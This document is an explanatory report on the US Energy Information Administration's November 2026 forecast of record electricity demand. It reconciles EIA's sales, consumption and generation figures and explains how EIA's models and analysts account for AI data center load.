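# EIA's November 2026 Forecast of Record US Electricity Demand and the Part Played by AI Data Centers

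## What EIA forecast in November 2026

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical and analytical agency of the US Department of Energy. It measures how much oil, gas, coal and electricity the country produces and uses, and it forecasts how those amounts will change. By law, its forecasts need no approval from any other federal official, so they are not statements of the department's policy.

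EIA publishes its near-term forecast every month in the Short-Term Energy Outlook (STEO), and each edition replaces the one before. The 2026 editions cover the period through the end of 2027. EIA completed the forecast for the November edition of the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) on November 5 and published it on November 10, with the next edition due on December 8. The November edition forecast that the United States would generate and use more electricity in 2026 than in any earlier year, and more again in 2027. Most press coverage attributed the growth to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and much else.

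This report gives electricity use in kilowatt-hours (kWh). One kWh is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. The average US household used about 10,500 kWh in 2024, according to EIA. National totals run into the trillions, so this report gives them in billions of kWh.

### The headline figures

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption (billion kWh) | 4,216 | 4,306 | 4,370 |
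| Increase on the year before (billion kWh) | | 90 | 64 |
| Increase on the year before (percent) | | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Increase as constant power (gigawatts) | | 10.3 | 7.3 |

The consumption totals are those that 吳 (2026), in *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高*, reported from Taipei the day after EIA's release; the other rows are arithmetic. (The Chinese text makes the national totals ten times too small, by writing the character for a hundred million where it needed a billion. The sector figures in the same article have the right units, and they only make sense beside totals of about 4,300 billion.)

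The last row of the table converts the yearly increases from kilowatt-hours, which measure energy, to gigawatts, which measure the rate of producing or using it. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and people usually describe power plants and data centers by that rate. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running continuously supplies 8.76 billion kWh. The 2026 increase of 90 billion kWh is therefore equivalent to about 10 gigawatts running all year, and the 2027 increase to about 7.

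A data center that drew a steady gigawatt would use 8.76 billion kWh a year. The national increase in 2026 would supply ten of these, about a hundred 100-megawatt sites, or 8.6 million average households. A few dozen big sites are therefore enough to noticeably change the national total, which was true of hardly any kind of customer that utilities used to connect. These comparisons don't show where the extra electricity actually goes.

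Two cautions apply to anyone who takes these numbers and calculates with them.

EIA was still revising its figure for 2025 consumption in November 2026. A month earlier it had put the total at 4,195 billion kWh, according to C-Level's *Consumo de energia nos EUA deve bater recordes em 2026 e 2027* (2026), a Reuters story that a Brazilian business site carried in Portuguese. The November figure is 21 billion kWh higher, a revision equal to nearly a quarter of the increase forecast for 2026. A growth rate should therefore be calculated from two numbers in the same edition. Subtracting October's 2025 figure from November's 2026 forecast gives an increase of 111 billion kWh, but about a fifth of that comes from the revision.

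The 2026 figure is only partly a forecast, since ten months of the year had passed by early November. The data arrive late, however. EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026), published on August 26, included sales figures only through June. It showed first-half sales only 1.2% above those in the first half of 2025. These figures are preliminary, and sales are slightly less than total consumption, but a 2.1% rise for the full year still implies noticeably faster growth in the second half.

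### What the total is made of

*Electricity consumption*, in EIA's usage, is the sum of two things: sales to ultimate customers and direct use.

*Sales to ultimate customers* are sales of electricity by utilities and power marketers to customers who will use it rather than resell it. EIA reports them for four sectors: residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. The transportation sector is tiny, at about 7 billion kWh a year. The commercial sector includes offices, shops, public buildings and, normally, data centers. EIA notes that some utilities classify customers by line of business and others by how much electricity they use. Under the second method, a very large data center could be counted as industrial.

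*Direct use* is electricity that a commercial or industrial site, such as a paper mill with its own turbine, generates and uses itself. EIA also includes power that a plant passes to a neighboring facility when there is no revenue information for the transfer. A data center running on its own gas turbines therefore adds to national consumption but not to commercial sales.

*Generation* is the electricity that power plants produce. It exceeds consumption, mainly because some is lost on the way to the customer. *Capacity* is the most that a plant can produce at one moment, in gigawatts. A solar farm with a gigawatt of capacity generates much less than 8.76 billion kWh in a year because it gets near full output only when the sun is high. *Load* is the electricity that customers in a grid region are drawing. It rises and falls through the day, and grid operators have to meet its highest point.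 An annual total doesn't show that peak, even when converted into average gigawatts as in the table.

### The sectors

吳 reports that EIA forecasts 2026 sales of 1,546 billion kWh to residential customers, 1,557 billion to commercial customers and 1,061 billion to industrial customers. These figures are secondhand, so the table of sales by sector and region that EIA issues with each edition is a better source for calculations. They are consistent with the total of 4,306 billion kWh. The three add up to 4,164 billion, or about 4,171 billion with transportation, which leaves roughly 135 billion for direct use, close to EIA's figure of 136 billion for 2024.

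Commercial customers are forecast to buy more electricity than households in 2026, for the first time on record, as SEJ's *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027*, a digest of a Reuters story from July, pointed out. In 2016 households were ahead by 44 billion kWh. By the twelve months to June 2026, commercial sales were already higher, at 1,517 billion kWh against 1,511 billion for homes, according to EIA.

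Commercial sales are forecast to exceed residential sales by only 11 billion kWh for the calendar year. Household use varies with the weather, and residential sales fell by 59 billion kWh between 2022 and 2023. A cold December could shrink or even reverse the lead while commercial demand continued to grow, as it has every year since 2020.

EIA forecasts that industry will buy 1,061 billion kWh, just below the industrial record of 1,064 billion, which C-Level dates to 2000. It expects record purchases by homes, by commercial buildings and by the country as a whole.

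### Why a record means little by itself

The word "record," which appeared in nearly every headline about the forecast, is less informative than it seems. Consumption in 2025 was already the highest ever, so any increase in 2026 would set another record.

Demand records were harder to set in earlier years because demand barely grew. In an article that CleanTechnica (2025) reposted, EIA described relatively little change in US electricity demand between 2005 and 2020. *Soaring U.S. electricity demand boosts gas-fired generation and revives coal-fired plants* (Jaffe, 2026) cites an EIA analysis in which growth averaged 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2019 and 1.7% a year since 2020. The earlier rate adds up to about 1.4% over 14 years, which is less than the growth EIA now expects in 2026 alone.

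The yearly sales figures show what the flat period looked like near its end, and how it gave way.

| Year | Sales to ultimate customers (billion kWh) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3,762 | |
| 2017 | 3,723 | −1.0% |
| 2018 | 3,859 | +3.6% |
| 2019 | 3,811 | −1.2% |
| 2020 | 3,718 | −2.5% |
| 2021 | 3,806 | +2.4% |
| 2022 | 3,927 | +3.2% |
| 2023 | 3,874 | −1.3% |
| 2024 | 3,975 | +2.6% |
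| 2025 | 4,058 | +2.1% |

These figures come from EIA's August release, so the 2025 value predates the upward revision in the November forecast. When demand fluctuates around a flat trend, one unusually high year can remain the record for a long time, and demand in 2018 was higher than in any of the next three years. New records are normal once the trend rises, even slowly, with exceptions such as 2023.

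Starting from 2020 also makes growth look somewhat faster, because commercial sales fell by more than 5% that year as offices and shops closed during the pandemic. Total sales grew by about 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2025, but by closer to 1% a year from 2019 to 2025. Both rates are well above the 0.1% of the flat period, so growth did pick up, but part of the early rise was recovery from the pandemic.

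The duration of the growth is a better measure of how unusual it is. In January, when EIA (2026) released its first forecasts for 2027, it expected demand to rise for four years in a row for the first time since 2007, with the strongest four-year growth since 2000. The November figures continue that run of increases, but they don't show national growth speeding up. Sales grew by 2.6% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, and EIA forecasts that consumption will grow by 2.1% in 2026 and 1.5% in 2027. On these numbers, the country has moved from no growth to moderate growth.

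### Two statements of the causes

EIA and the press explained the November forecast differently. On its electricity page, EIA attributed the rise in generation in 2026 to growing commercial demand and a hot summer. It expected commercial and industrial demand to keep rising in 2027, partly offset by lower residential use because it assumed a milder summer. The page does not mention data centers, AI, electric heating or electric vehicles.

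吳, writing about the same forecast, attributed the rising demand to the rapid expansion of AI data centers and a general trend toward electrification, meaning the switch from burning fuel to using electricity, and did not mention weather. Reuters had given the same explanation with each monthly edition for most of the year, in almost the same wording each time. It said demand was rising because of data centers for AI and cryptocurrency, and because homes and businesses were using more electricity and less fossil fuel for heat and transportation.

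The coverage did attribute more of the growth to data centers as the year went on. In February, Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) attributed the surge in demand "in part" to them. The July story that SEJ excerpted used "in large part", and the Portuguese version that C-Level ran in October used "principalmente" (mainly), although the translation may explain some of that last change.

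EIA itself, not just journalists, has linked the growth in demand to data centers. In January, it called demand from large computing centers the driving factor, under a headline that described the growth as "fueled by data centers". In August, Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026) again cited EIA for data centers as the main driver. A month later, Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*, reported that EIA expected data centers and an expansion of manufacturing to push electricity use up. So EIA's emphasis has varied from one edition to the next.

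The two accounts also overlap. Data centers are mostly commercial customers, so a statement that commercial demand is growing may be a broader description of data center growth, or it may cover much else as well. Each account gives two causes, and they disagree more sharply about the other one. EIA gave a hot summer in November, while the press account gives electrification, and neither of these causes appears in both accounts.

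EIA and Reuters differ partly because they were explaining different things. EIA was explaining why one year's generation would be higher than the last, and weather can easily account for part of a one-year change. Reuters was explaining why demand has been climbing for several years, which a single hot summer does little to explain. Neither statement includes a measurement of how much of the 90 billion kWh is due to each cause.

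EIA's January release supports the claim that the agency attributes the growth in demand to data centers. Its November electricity page cites only commercial demand and the weather, and neither document mentions AI.

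## Reconciling electricity used with electricity generated

EIA's November forecast contains four totals for 2026 that a news report might call "US electricity". Utilities and marketers sell about 4,171 billion kWh, customers consume 4,306 billion, the electric power sector generates almost 4,390 billion, and all power plants together generate 4,539 billion. These totals are consistent, but the largest is 9% above the smallest, a gap several times the growth forecast for the year. A growth rate calculated by comparing one year's figure from one series with another year's figure from a different series is therefore meaningless.

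### From sales to generation

Transportation and direct use account for the 142 billion kWh difference between total consumption and the 2026 sales that 吳 reports for homes, commercial customers and industry. The transportation sector is mostly railways. Utilities report the electricity used to charge electric cars under the home or business where the driver plugged in, according to EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025).

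Each STEO has an overview table of the electricity industry that gives the whole balance. EIA's August version helps show how the November totals fit together.

| 2026 forecast (billion kWh) | August edition | November edition |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to homes, commercial customers and industry | 4,123 | 4,164 |
| plus sales to transportation | 7 | about 7 |
| plus direct use | 138 | about 135 |
| **Consumption** | **4,268** | **4,306** |
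| plus losses and unaccounted for, minus net imports | 240 | 233 |
| **Generation, all sectors** | **4,508** | **4,539** |
| Generation, electric power sector only | 4,353 | almost 4,390 |

The November figures for direct use and for the line below consumption come from subtraction. The August figures are EIA's own, apart from simple sums. In August, the 240 billion is 248 billion of losses and unaccounted electricity minus 8 billion of net imports.

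Net imports are imports minus exports, and almost all of this trade is with Canada and Mexico. They are subtracted from electricity use because no US plant generated that electricity. Net imports are small because exports offset much of the imports. In 2024 the country imported 33 billion kWh and exported 19 billion.

"Generation" here means net generation, which excludes the electricity that power plants use to run themselves, as EIA's *Electricity explained* sets out. EIA also counts storage on a net basis. A battery or a pumped-storage reservoir gives back less electricity than it takes in, so its net generation is negative (about −7 billion kWh for pumped storage in the August forecast for 2026). Storage losses therefore reduce the generation total and do not widen the gap between generation and use.

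### Two totals for generation

The smaller generation figure, almost 4,390 billion kWh, covers the electric power sector. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) defines this sector as plants whose primary business is selling electricity, or electricity and heat, to the public. The larger figure, 4,539 billion kWh, adds plants that belong to factories, businesses and institutions. Most of these plants also produce heat for the site. In August, EIA put their output at 138 billion kWh for industrial plants and 17 billion for commercial ones. The owners use about nine-tenths of this output on site, which the table lists as direct use, and the rest goes to the grid.

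Consumption should be compared with the all-sector total, because consumption includes direct use and the power-sector total leaves out most of the plants that supply direct use. The power-sector total is a closer match for sales. Subtracting consumption from the power-sector total leaves only 84 billion kWh, which is too low and would imply that the grid lost less than 2% of the electricity it carried.

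The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a trade group, made a bigger error in summarizing an earlier edition. NAM's *EIA* gives 4,260 billion kWh as US solar generation in 2025, but a few lines later puts utility-scale solar at 290 billion kWh. Renewables Now's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* reproduces EIA's original wording, which gives 4,260 billion kWh as the output of the entire electric power sector.

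That earlier edition also forecast that the power sector would generate 4,423 billion kWh in 2027. The November edition gives 4,425 billion kWh for all sectors in 2025. Someone who compared the two figures without noticing the difference in scope would conclude that US generation was not expected to grow between 2025 and 2027.

### What the losses line contains

Nobody meters electricity losses, so EIA adds generation and imports, subtracts exports and end use, and records the remainder as "losses and unaccounted for". The totals therefore always balance, even if some of the figures are inaccurate. Most of the remainder is presumably heat lost from wires and transformers, but it also includes estimation error and differences in timing between surveys.

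The timing differences can be large within a year. Plants report generation by calendar month, while sales come from bills that cover 28 to 35 days and run across month ends, as EIA notes. In August 2026, generation was 6.8% higher than a year earlier, but sales were only 4.6% higher. Some of that difference is probably electricity used for air conditioning in late August but billed in September.

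The quarterly figures for 2025 support the same conclusion. Wires lose a larger share of power when they are heavily loaded, so physical losses should peak in summer. Yet the line was only 56 billion kWh in the third quarter, when generation was highest, compared with 67 billion in the second and 68 billion in the fourth. A billing lag would produce this pattern, because the bills for hot days in late June and cold days in late December arrive in the following quarter. Over a full year, most of the effect cancels, leaving only the lag at the start and end of the year.

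### Why generation grows faster than consumption in 2026

According to the November edition, generation rises by 114 billion kWh (2.6%) in 2026 and consumption by 90 billion kWh (2.1%). The difference of 24 billion kWh is what 2.7 gigawatts of capacity would produce running all year. In 2027, consumption rises more than generation, by 64 billion kWh compared with 56 billion kWh.

| Billion kWh | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
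|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, all sectors (November) | 4,309 | 4,425 | 4,539 | 4,595 |
| Consumption (November) | 4,111 | 4,216 | 4,306 | 4,370 |
| Gap (November) | 198 | 209 | 233 | 225 |
| Gap (August) | | 235 | 240 | 241 |

(For 2024, consumption is the sum of final sales and EIA's figure for direct use.)

Lower net imports explain part of the 24 billion kWh. In August, EIA expected net imports to fall from 12 billion kWh in 2025 to 8 billion in 2026, so US plants would have to generate 4 billion more to make up the difference. The actual fall may be larger. Net imports dropped from 12 billion in the first half of 2025 to about 1 billion in the first half of 2026, and the August forecast relied on a recovery in the second half. If net imports in the second half only matched those in the same period of 2025, the fall for the year would be about 10 billion.

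Losses explain a little more. The November totals, combined with August's import figures, imply that about 5% of the 2025 supply went to losses and unaccounted electricity. At that rate, the extra supply in 2026 would add 5 to 6 billion kWh of losses. That leaves roughly 14 billion of the 24 billion kWh unexplained, or about 9 billion if imports stayed low.

The mismatch comes mostly from EIA's revisions to its 2025 figures between the August and November editions. In August, the gap between generation and consumption grew by only 5 billion kWh from 2025 to 2026, and lower imports accounted for nearly all of that. By November, EIA had raised its figure for 2025 consumption and slightly lowered the one for 2025 generation. Those changes cut the 2025 gap by 26 billion kWh, but the 2026 gap shrank by only 7 billion, which added the other 19 billion to the growth between the two years.

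EIA's electricity page doesn't explain why the two years are treated differently, but the age of the data is one plausible reason. In its August sales release, EIA labeled the 2024 figures as final and the 2025 and 2026 figures as estimates from a sample of utilities. The gap is smallest in 2024, the year with final data, and the 2025 gap narrowed when EIA revised that year's figures. If the sample tends to miss some sales, the 2026 figure may rise later too. Applying the 2025 loss rate and August's import figures to 2026 would put consumption at about 4,320 billion kWh and growth at 2.5% instead of 2.1%. That is a guess from very few years, and the generation figures could also change.

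The timing of bills at the start and end of the year could also contribute slightly, since a 3% difference in two weeks of December sales is less than 5 billion kWh. The net imports line in the November overview table shows how much is due to trade. The balance does not separate energy lost as heat in the wires from sales that the surveys missed.

Net imports explain most of the change in the gap between electricity used and electricity generated in 2027. EIA's November forecast shows the gap narrowing by 8 billion kWh that year, and in August the agency expected net imports to recover by 6 billion kWh.

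Until the figures stop changing, 2.6% is the figure to use for how much more electricity power plants must produce in 2026, and 2.1% is the one to use for growth in customers' demand, though it may be low.

### Data centers that generate their own power

When a data center buys all its electricity from a utility, EIA counts the power plant's output in power-sector generation and normally counts the purchase in commercial sales. On-site power is harder to count, because electricity for the same computers can appear on different lines depending on who owns the generating equipment and how large it is.

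| Source of the site's power | Where EIA counts the generation | Where EIA counts the use |
|---|---|---|
| The grid | Mostly electric power sector | Sales, usually commercial |
| Its own turbines or solar farm, 1 megawatt or more | Commercial sector | Direct use |
| A power company's plant next door | Electric power sector | Sales if there is revenue information, otherwise direct use |
| Its own rooftop panels, under 1 megawatt in all | Small-scale solar, outside the totals | Nowhere |

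On EIA's annual survey of generators, the respondent gives each facility an industry code for its primary purpose, and that code determines the sector in which its generation is counted. Utility codes put a plant in the electric power sector; codes for manufacturing, mining, farming and construction put it in the industrial sector; and nearly all others, including data processing, put it in the commercial sector. Identical turbines serving identical data centers can therefore be counted in different sectors if one respondent describes the facility as a data center and the other describes it as a power plant.

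Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines at Colossus, the data center it built in Memphis, Tennessee, and also bought power from the city's utility. The purchased power counts as commercial sales, or possibly industrial sales if the utility sorts its customers by size. If xAI reports the turbines as part of a data center, their output counts as commercial generation and direct use. If a turbine supplier reports them as a power plant, the output counts as power-sector generation, and also as a sale to xAI when revenue information exists. EIA's national totals don't show which treatment applied to Colossus.

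When a site like this moves from the grid to its own turbines, direct use rises by as much as utility sales fall, and national consumption stays the same. Generation may fall slightly, because power made on site travels a shorter distance and less of it is lost. Growth in commercial sales therefore understates growth in data center demand where companies generate their own power, and total consumption is the more reliable measure.

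So far, EIA's forecast shows little self-supply of this kind. In August it expected all commercial-sector plants, including those at universities and military bases, to generate 16 billion kWh in 2025 and 19 billion in 2027. The increase equals about 340 megawatts running continuously, which one very large data center could use. Either EIA expects few data centers to run their own plants by then, or it expects most of those plants to be in the electric power sector, where they can't be told apart from other gas plants.

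Whether the surveys would count a new on-site plant depends on its size and age, and possibly on its connection to the grid. A gas plant for a large data center is far above the 1-megawatt threshold. But the monthly survey behind the early estimates covers a sample of about 1,900 plants, and EIA estimates the rest statistically, so a new plant outside the sample may not be measured directly until the annual survey. It is less clear whether a plant with no grid connection must report at all, because EIA's method notes give a size threshold but no rule for such plants. If it did not report, its electricity would be missing from both generation and consumption, so the omission would not appear as a gap between the two totals.

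A plant's output can also be counted as generation before it is counted as consumption. EIA estimates monthly direct use by multiplying the net generation of commercial and industrial plants by a fixed share, using the previous year's share for the most recent year. A power company's gas plant beside a data center is in neither category. Its output raises the generation total immediately, but if nobody reports a sale, the consumption estimate doesn't change. The electricity would then be counted under "losses and unaccounted for" until fuller annual data arrived. This could explain some of the 14 billion kWh unaccounted for in 2026, though no published figure shows that it does.

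EIA counts solar panels under the same rules as turbines, except for small installations. It classes a solar farm of a megawatt or more as utility-scale, even on a data center's own grounds. It estimates the output of smaller installations separately and leaves it out of the national balance. Installations that small could not supply even 1% of a 100-megawatt data center's power, so leaving them out hardly affects how much of data centers' electricity use is counted.

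Small-scale solar matters more for the country as a whole. In August, EIA expected it to generate 105 billion kWh in 2026, up from 93 billion in 2025, with two-thirds of it on homes. People use this electricity, but the headline increase of 90 billion kWh omits most of the extra 12 billion. The exception is power that a solar company sells to a building's occupant from panels the company owns on the roof. EIA includes these sales in consumption but leaves the panels out of generation, which makes the losses line slightly smaller than it should be.

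## How EIA produces the forecast

EIA produces the STEO with its Short-Term Integrated Forecasting System, a set of linked statistical models. EIA's *Estimating Re-fitting Frequencies for Short-term Energy Models* (2019) reports that the system had more than 440 equations, covering petroleum prices, gas demand, electricity generation and much else.

EIA starts its electricity forecast with survey data on past sales and generation, then adds forecasts of the economy and the weather. It uses equations to forecast sales for each sector and region from these inputs, and a power-market model to estimate which plants would run.

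### Past sales

About 500 companies, including most investor-owned utilities, report their sales in each sector to EIA every month, according to EIA's documentation for this part of the model, *Short-Term Energy Outlook Retail Electricity Sales Module* (2023). EIA uses these figures to estimate monthly sales for utilities that report only once a year.

Survey results take roughly two months to arrive, so EIA covers the gap with weekly electricity output figures from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. These figures follow total sales closely but are less useful for dividing the total among homes, businesses and factories.

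The most recent "actual" figures in any edition are therefore partly estimates. EIA completed the October edition on October 1 and put third-quarter consumption 4% above the same quarter a year earlier. With the usual lag, it would have had survey data for only one month of that quarter.

### The economy and the weather

EIA runs S&P Global's short-term model of the US economy with its own energy price forecasts as inputs. (The 2023 documentation uses the older name, IHS Markit.) A change in EIA's oil price forecast can therefore affect its electricity forecast, by way of jobs and incomes. The November edition has these assumptions:

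| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Non-farm employment (millions) | 158.4 | 158.9 | 159.7 |
| Industrial production (2017 = 100) | 101.2 | 102.7 | 103.8 |
| Change in cooling degree days | −5.8% | +10.4% | −5.9% |
| Change in heating degree days | +9.0% | −7.6% | +5.6% |

The economic assumptions can move a good deal between editions. In September, EIA had GDP growing by 2.1% in 2026 and 2.4% in 2027.

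Degree days measure how much heating or cooling the weather requires. A day that averages 80°F has 15 cooling degree days because it is 15 degrees above a base of 65°F, and a day that averages 50°F has 15 heating degree days. EIA takes state figures from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and weights them by current population, so migration to hotter states raises the national count of cooling degree days even if no state gets warmer.

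EIA (2023) forecasts weather by combining NOAA's forecast with a 30-year trendline. When it adopted this method in May 2023, its forecast of cooling degree days rose by 8% for 2023 and 12% for 2024. The trendline presumably matters most for the later months of the forecast. EIA assumes a milder summer in 2027 than in 2026, but the percentages in the table still imply about 4% more cooling degree days in 2027 than in 2025.

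EIA also updates its weather assumptions each month. In the October edition, it assumed that winter temperatures would be near average. October was warm, with 20% fewer heating degree days than EIA had forecast, and in November EIA assumed that the warmth would last through December. That lowers its forecast of electricity use for heating at the end of 2026.

### The equation for commercial sales

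Most data centers are commercial customers, so the commercial equation matters most here. EIA estimates a separate one for each of the nine census divisions, which are groups of neighboring states, and treats Alaska and Hawaii apart from the rest of the Pacific division. EIA lists the variables and describes the equations as linear regressions, but does not print them. Written out, the general form would be:

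$$S_t = a + b_1P_t + b_2I_t + b_3Y_t + b_4C_t + b_5H_t + b_6E_t + m_t + \phi S_{t-1} + e_t$$

| Term | Meaning | EIA's comments |
|---|---|---|
| $S_t$ | Commercial sales in the division in month $t$, in billion kWh per day | |
| $P_t$ | Commercial electricity price, in cents per kWh | No significant effect in most divisions |
| $I_t$ | Consumer price index | |
| $Y_t$ | Personal disposable income, before adjusting for inflation | |
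| $C_t$, $H_t$ | Cooling and heating degree days | Significant everywhere |
| $E_t$ | Private-sector employment | Significant in most divisions |
| $m_t$ | Adjustments for the time of year, or for odd months such as one with a hurricane | In some equations |
| $\phi S_{t-1}$ | A fraction of the previous month's sales | In most equations |
| $a$, $e_t$ | A constant, and the error | |

Each coefficient, $b_1$ to $b_6$, is the change in sales associated with a one-unit change in its variable when the others are held fixed. In an older description of the system, EIA says it usually estimates the coefficients by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors over past months. The price index probably converts prices and incomes into real terms, although it has its own term in the equation as written here.

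None of these variables measures data centers, and the documentation does not mention them. It lists cooling, heating, ventilation and lighting as the main commercial uses of electricity, and includes computers in office buildings among the other uses. That was a fair description of the sector for decades, but a data center employs few people for the electricity it uses, and its demand depends much less on the weather than an office's does.

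The term for the previous month's sales carries some data center demand into the forecast, but not for long. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center has just opened and uses 24 million kWh a day, and nothing else in the equation has changed. If $\phi$ were 0.5 (an invented value, since the documentation gives no coefficients), the forecast would include 12 million of those kWh the next month and 6 million the month after. By the sixth month it would include less than 0.4 million, while the data center would still be using 24 million.

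Re-estimating the coefficients with newer data would help somewhat. The regression would attribute some of the past growth in data centers to variables that rose at the same time, such as nominal income, which rises nearly every year. That growth could then continue in the forecast as a kind of trend, but at the pace of income, which has little to do with how fast developers are building.

EIA's recent forecasts suggest that its analysts don't rely on the equation alone. In October, EIA expected commercial demand to grow by 2.8% in 2027. In November, it assumed that employment would rise by only 0.5% that year and that cooling degree days would fall. Higher incomes and a colder winter could account for some of the forecast growth, but much of it probably reflects information outside the equation.

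EIA uses separate equations for the other sectors. It forecasts the number of residential customers and multiplies it by use per customer, which depends mostly on the weather. Industrial sales depend on electricity and gas prices and on an index of industrial production that gives more weight to industries that buy more electricity. If a utility classes a large data center as industrial, the data center's demand is no easier to forecast, because an index of factory output doesn't measure computing.

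The documentation dates from January 2023, and EIA may have changed the equations since. S&P Global reported that EIA is also replacing the whole system, which the agency describes as a quarter of a century old, and expects to finish in 2027. In March, EIA (2026) announced that it was using a new model of oil and gas production. Once EIA replaces the electricity equations, a jump in the forecast between two editions could come from the new model rather than a change in demand.

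### How data centers enter the forecast

EIA's analysts can override the equations. Most of the equations have what EIA calls an *add factor*, an amount an analyst adds to or subtracts from the result. The documentation gives long power outages and extreme weather as examples of when to use one. EIA (2020) also listed regulatory changes among the events that call for analysts' judgment.

EIA has adjusted its forecasts for data centers since at least June 2024, when it raised its forecast of electricity consumption to account for their demand, according to RBN Energy, an energy consultancy. In August 2026 it lowered its forecast for Texas eight days after the governor announced a pause in data center development, too soon for the pause to have affected any sales data.

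EIA also uses forecasts from grid operators. EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026) explains that the February baseline for load reflected the latest forecasts from PJM and ERCOT, along with forecasts of the economy and the weather. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, and ERCOT runs the grid in most of Texas. Both operators consider what utilities tell them about large customers that want to connect. Lists of planned data centers, including any mistakes in them, therefore influence EIA's forecast indirectly.

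| Route into the forecast | What EIA has documented | What it has left out |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in past sales | The variables, and the use of the previous month's sales | The coefficients, and so the size of any trend |
| Analysts' adjustments | That most equations allow them, and that data centers prompted changes in June 2024 and August 2026 | The size of the adjustment in each sector and month |
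| Grid operators' forecasts | That the February 2026 baseline reflected those of PJM and ERCOT | How much weight they get, and what EIA uses for other regions |
| Lists of large new customers | No direct use | Whether analysts check individual projects |

EIA forecasts sales by census division but generation for 12 electricity supply regions, which mostly follow the areas that grid operators manage (EIA, 2019). PJM's territory includes parts of four census divisions, and its forecast covers all customers together, while EIA forecasts homes, businesses and factories separately. To use PJM's number in the sales forecast, EIA has to decide how much of the growth belongs in each division and sector, and it hasn't published a rule for that.

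The order of the steps is unclear too. In the 2023 documentation, total sales are an input for calculating load, while the 2026 article describes a load forecast that draws directly on the grid operators' numbers. EIA may calculate one first and adjust the other to match, or revise each in turn. Either way, nobody outside the agency can work out from the commercial sales forecast how many kWh EIA attributes to data centers.

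### Which plants run

After forecasting load for each region, EIA estimates which plants would supply it. According to its 2026 article, the generation and price results come from the UPLAN Network Power Model, a commercial program. Models of this kind simulate a power market by meeting demand with the plants that are cheapest to run at that moment and adding more expensive ones as demand rises.

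Wind and solar farms have no fuel to pay for, so they run whenever the wind or sun allows. Nuclear plants run nearly all the time. EIA's forecast of generation from these sources mostly follows its forecast of their capacity, according to its *STEO Between the Lines* (2023). Gas and coal plants supply most of the rest, and much of the split between them depends on the relative cost of the two fuels. An error in EIA's gas price forecast would therefore change the amounts of gas and coal power much more than total generation.

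The total demand forecast doesn't respond much to the supply of power plants either. A shortage of plants would raise wholesale prices in the model, but the price of electricity has no significant effect on commercial sales in most of EIA's equations. EIA leaves it to grid managers to ensure that new customers don't connect faster than the grid can serve them.

### Planned plants

EIA takes its list of future plants from its Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory, which covers utility-scale plants. Each month, EIA asks companies about the status of new generators due to start commercial operation within 12 months and about existing generators due to retire in that period. An annual survey also covers planned plants.

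The inventory records what companies intend to do, and a project can still be waiting for equipment, a grid connection or a court ruling. In February, EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reported plans for 86 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, "a record if realized", compared with 53 gigawatts added in 2025. The plans included two offshore wind farms, Vineyard Wind 1 and Revolution Wind, that had already been delayed.

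By October, EIA was forecasting less solar than developers had planned. The February inventory listed 43.4 gigawatts of new solar for 2026, but the October forecast showed total solar capacity rising by only 30 gigawatts that year and by 41 gigawatts in 2027. The 13-gigawatt gap for 2026 is too large to be explained by differences between the two series, which were about 2 gigawatts apart for additions in 2025. The most likely explanation is that many projects were delayed until 2027.

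EIA's analysts can correct the inventory when they have better information. Early in 2023, for example, Southern Company's survey response listed a March start date for a new reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia. The company had also told investors that the reactor might not be ready until May or June, and EIA used June.

EIA may raise its solar forecast for the second year to allow for plants that no company has reported. Developers can build a solar farm fairly quickly, so the inventory is less complete for projects more than a year away. This adjustment matters more in a January edition, which looks almost two years ahead, than in November's, which looks about 14 months ahead.

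For most other kinds of plant, forecast errors are more likely to come from delays than from unexpected openings. Gas plants and grid connections take years to build, and EIA considers it unlikely that companies will finish more capacity by the end of 2027 than its forecast already includes. A delay can also reduce generation without changing year-end capacity. A solar farm that opens in December instead of June still counts toward that year's capacity, but it misses the sunniest months and generates almost nothing that year.

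### The cut-off date

The November forecast excludes events and data releases after November 5, when EIA completed it. For the February edition, EIA finished its modeling on February 5, so it left out new figures from even its own monthly petroleum and natural gas reports, which came out on February 6.

Many inputs are older than the cut-off date. In early November, EIA's electricity sales survey probably had data only through August. Companies report their construction plans monthly, and grid operators update their long-term load forecasts less often. A data center project that fell through in October could easily still be in the November totals.

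### A single number for each year

The November edition has a single figure for electricity consumption in each of 2026 and 2027, without a range. EIA does show a range for the natural gas price, which it can calculate from the prices of options on the New York Mercantile Exchange. No similar market exists for national electricity consumption.

A margin of error calculated from the regression equations would understate the forecast's uncertainty. It would reflect how far past sales fell from the equations' estimates, but not possible errors in the weather and economic forecasts or in the analysts' adjustments. Those adjustments may account for most of the uncertainty about data centers.

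A reader therefore can't tell from the November edition whether EIA considers 4,400 billion kWh in 2027 nearly as likely as 4,370 billion, or very unlikely. In March, EIA published a scenario with faster demand growth but gave no probability for it. The accuracy of earlier editions is a better guide to the likely error.

### The Annual Energy Outlook

News reports often cite "EIA forecasts" without naming the publication. EIA also publishes the Annual Energy Outlook, which extends to 2050 and comes from a separate model, the National Energy Modeling System. EIA's *Handbook of Energy Modeling Methods* (2024) describes both systems.

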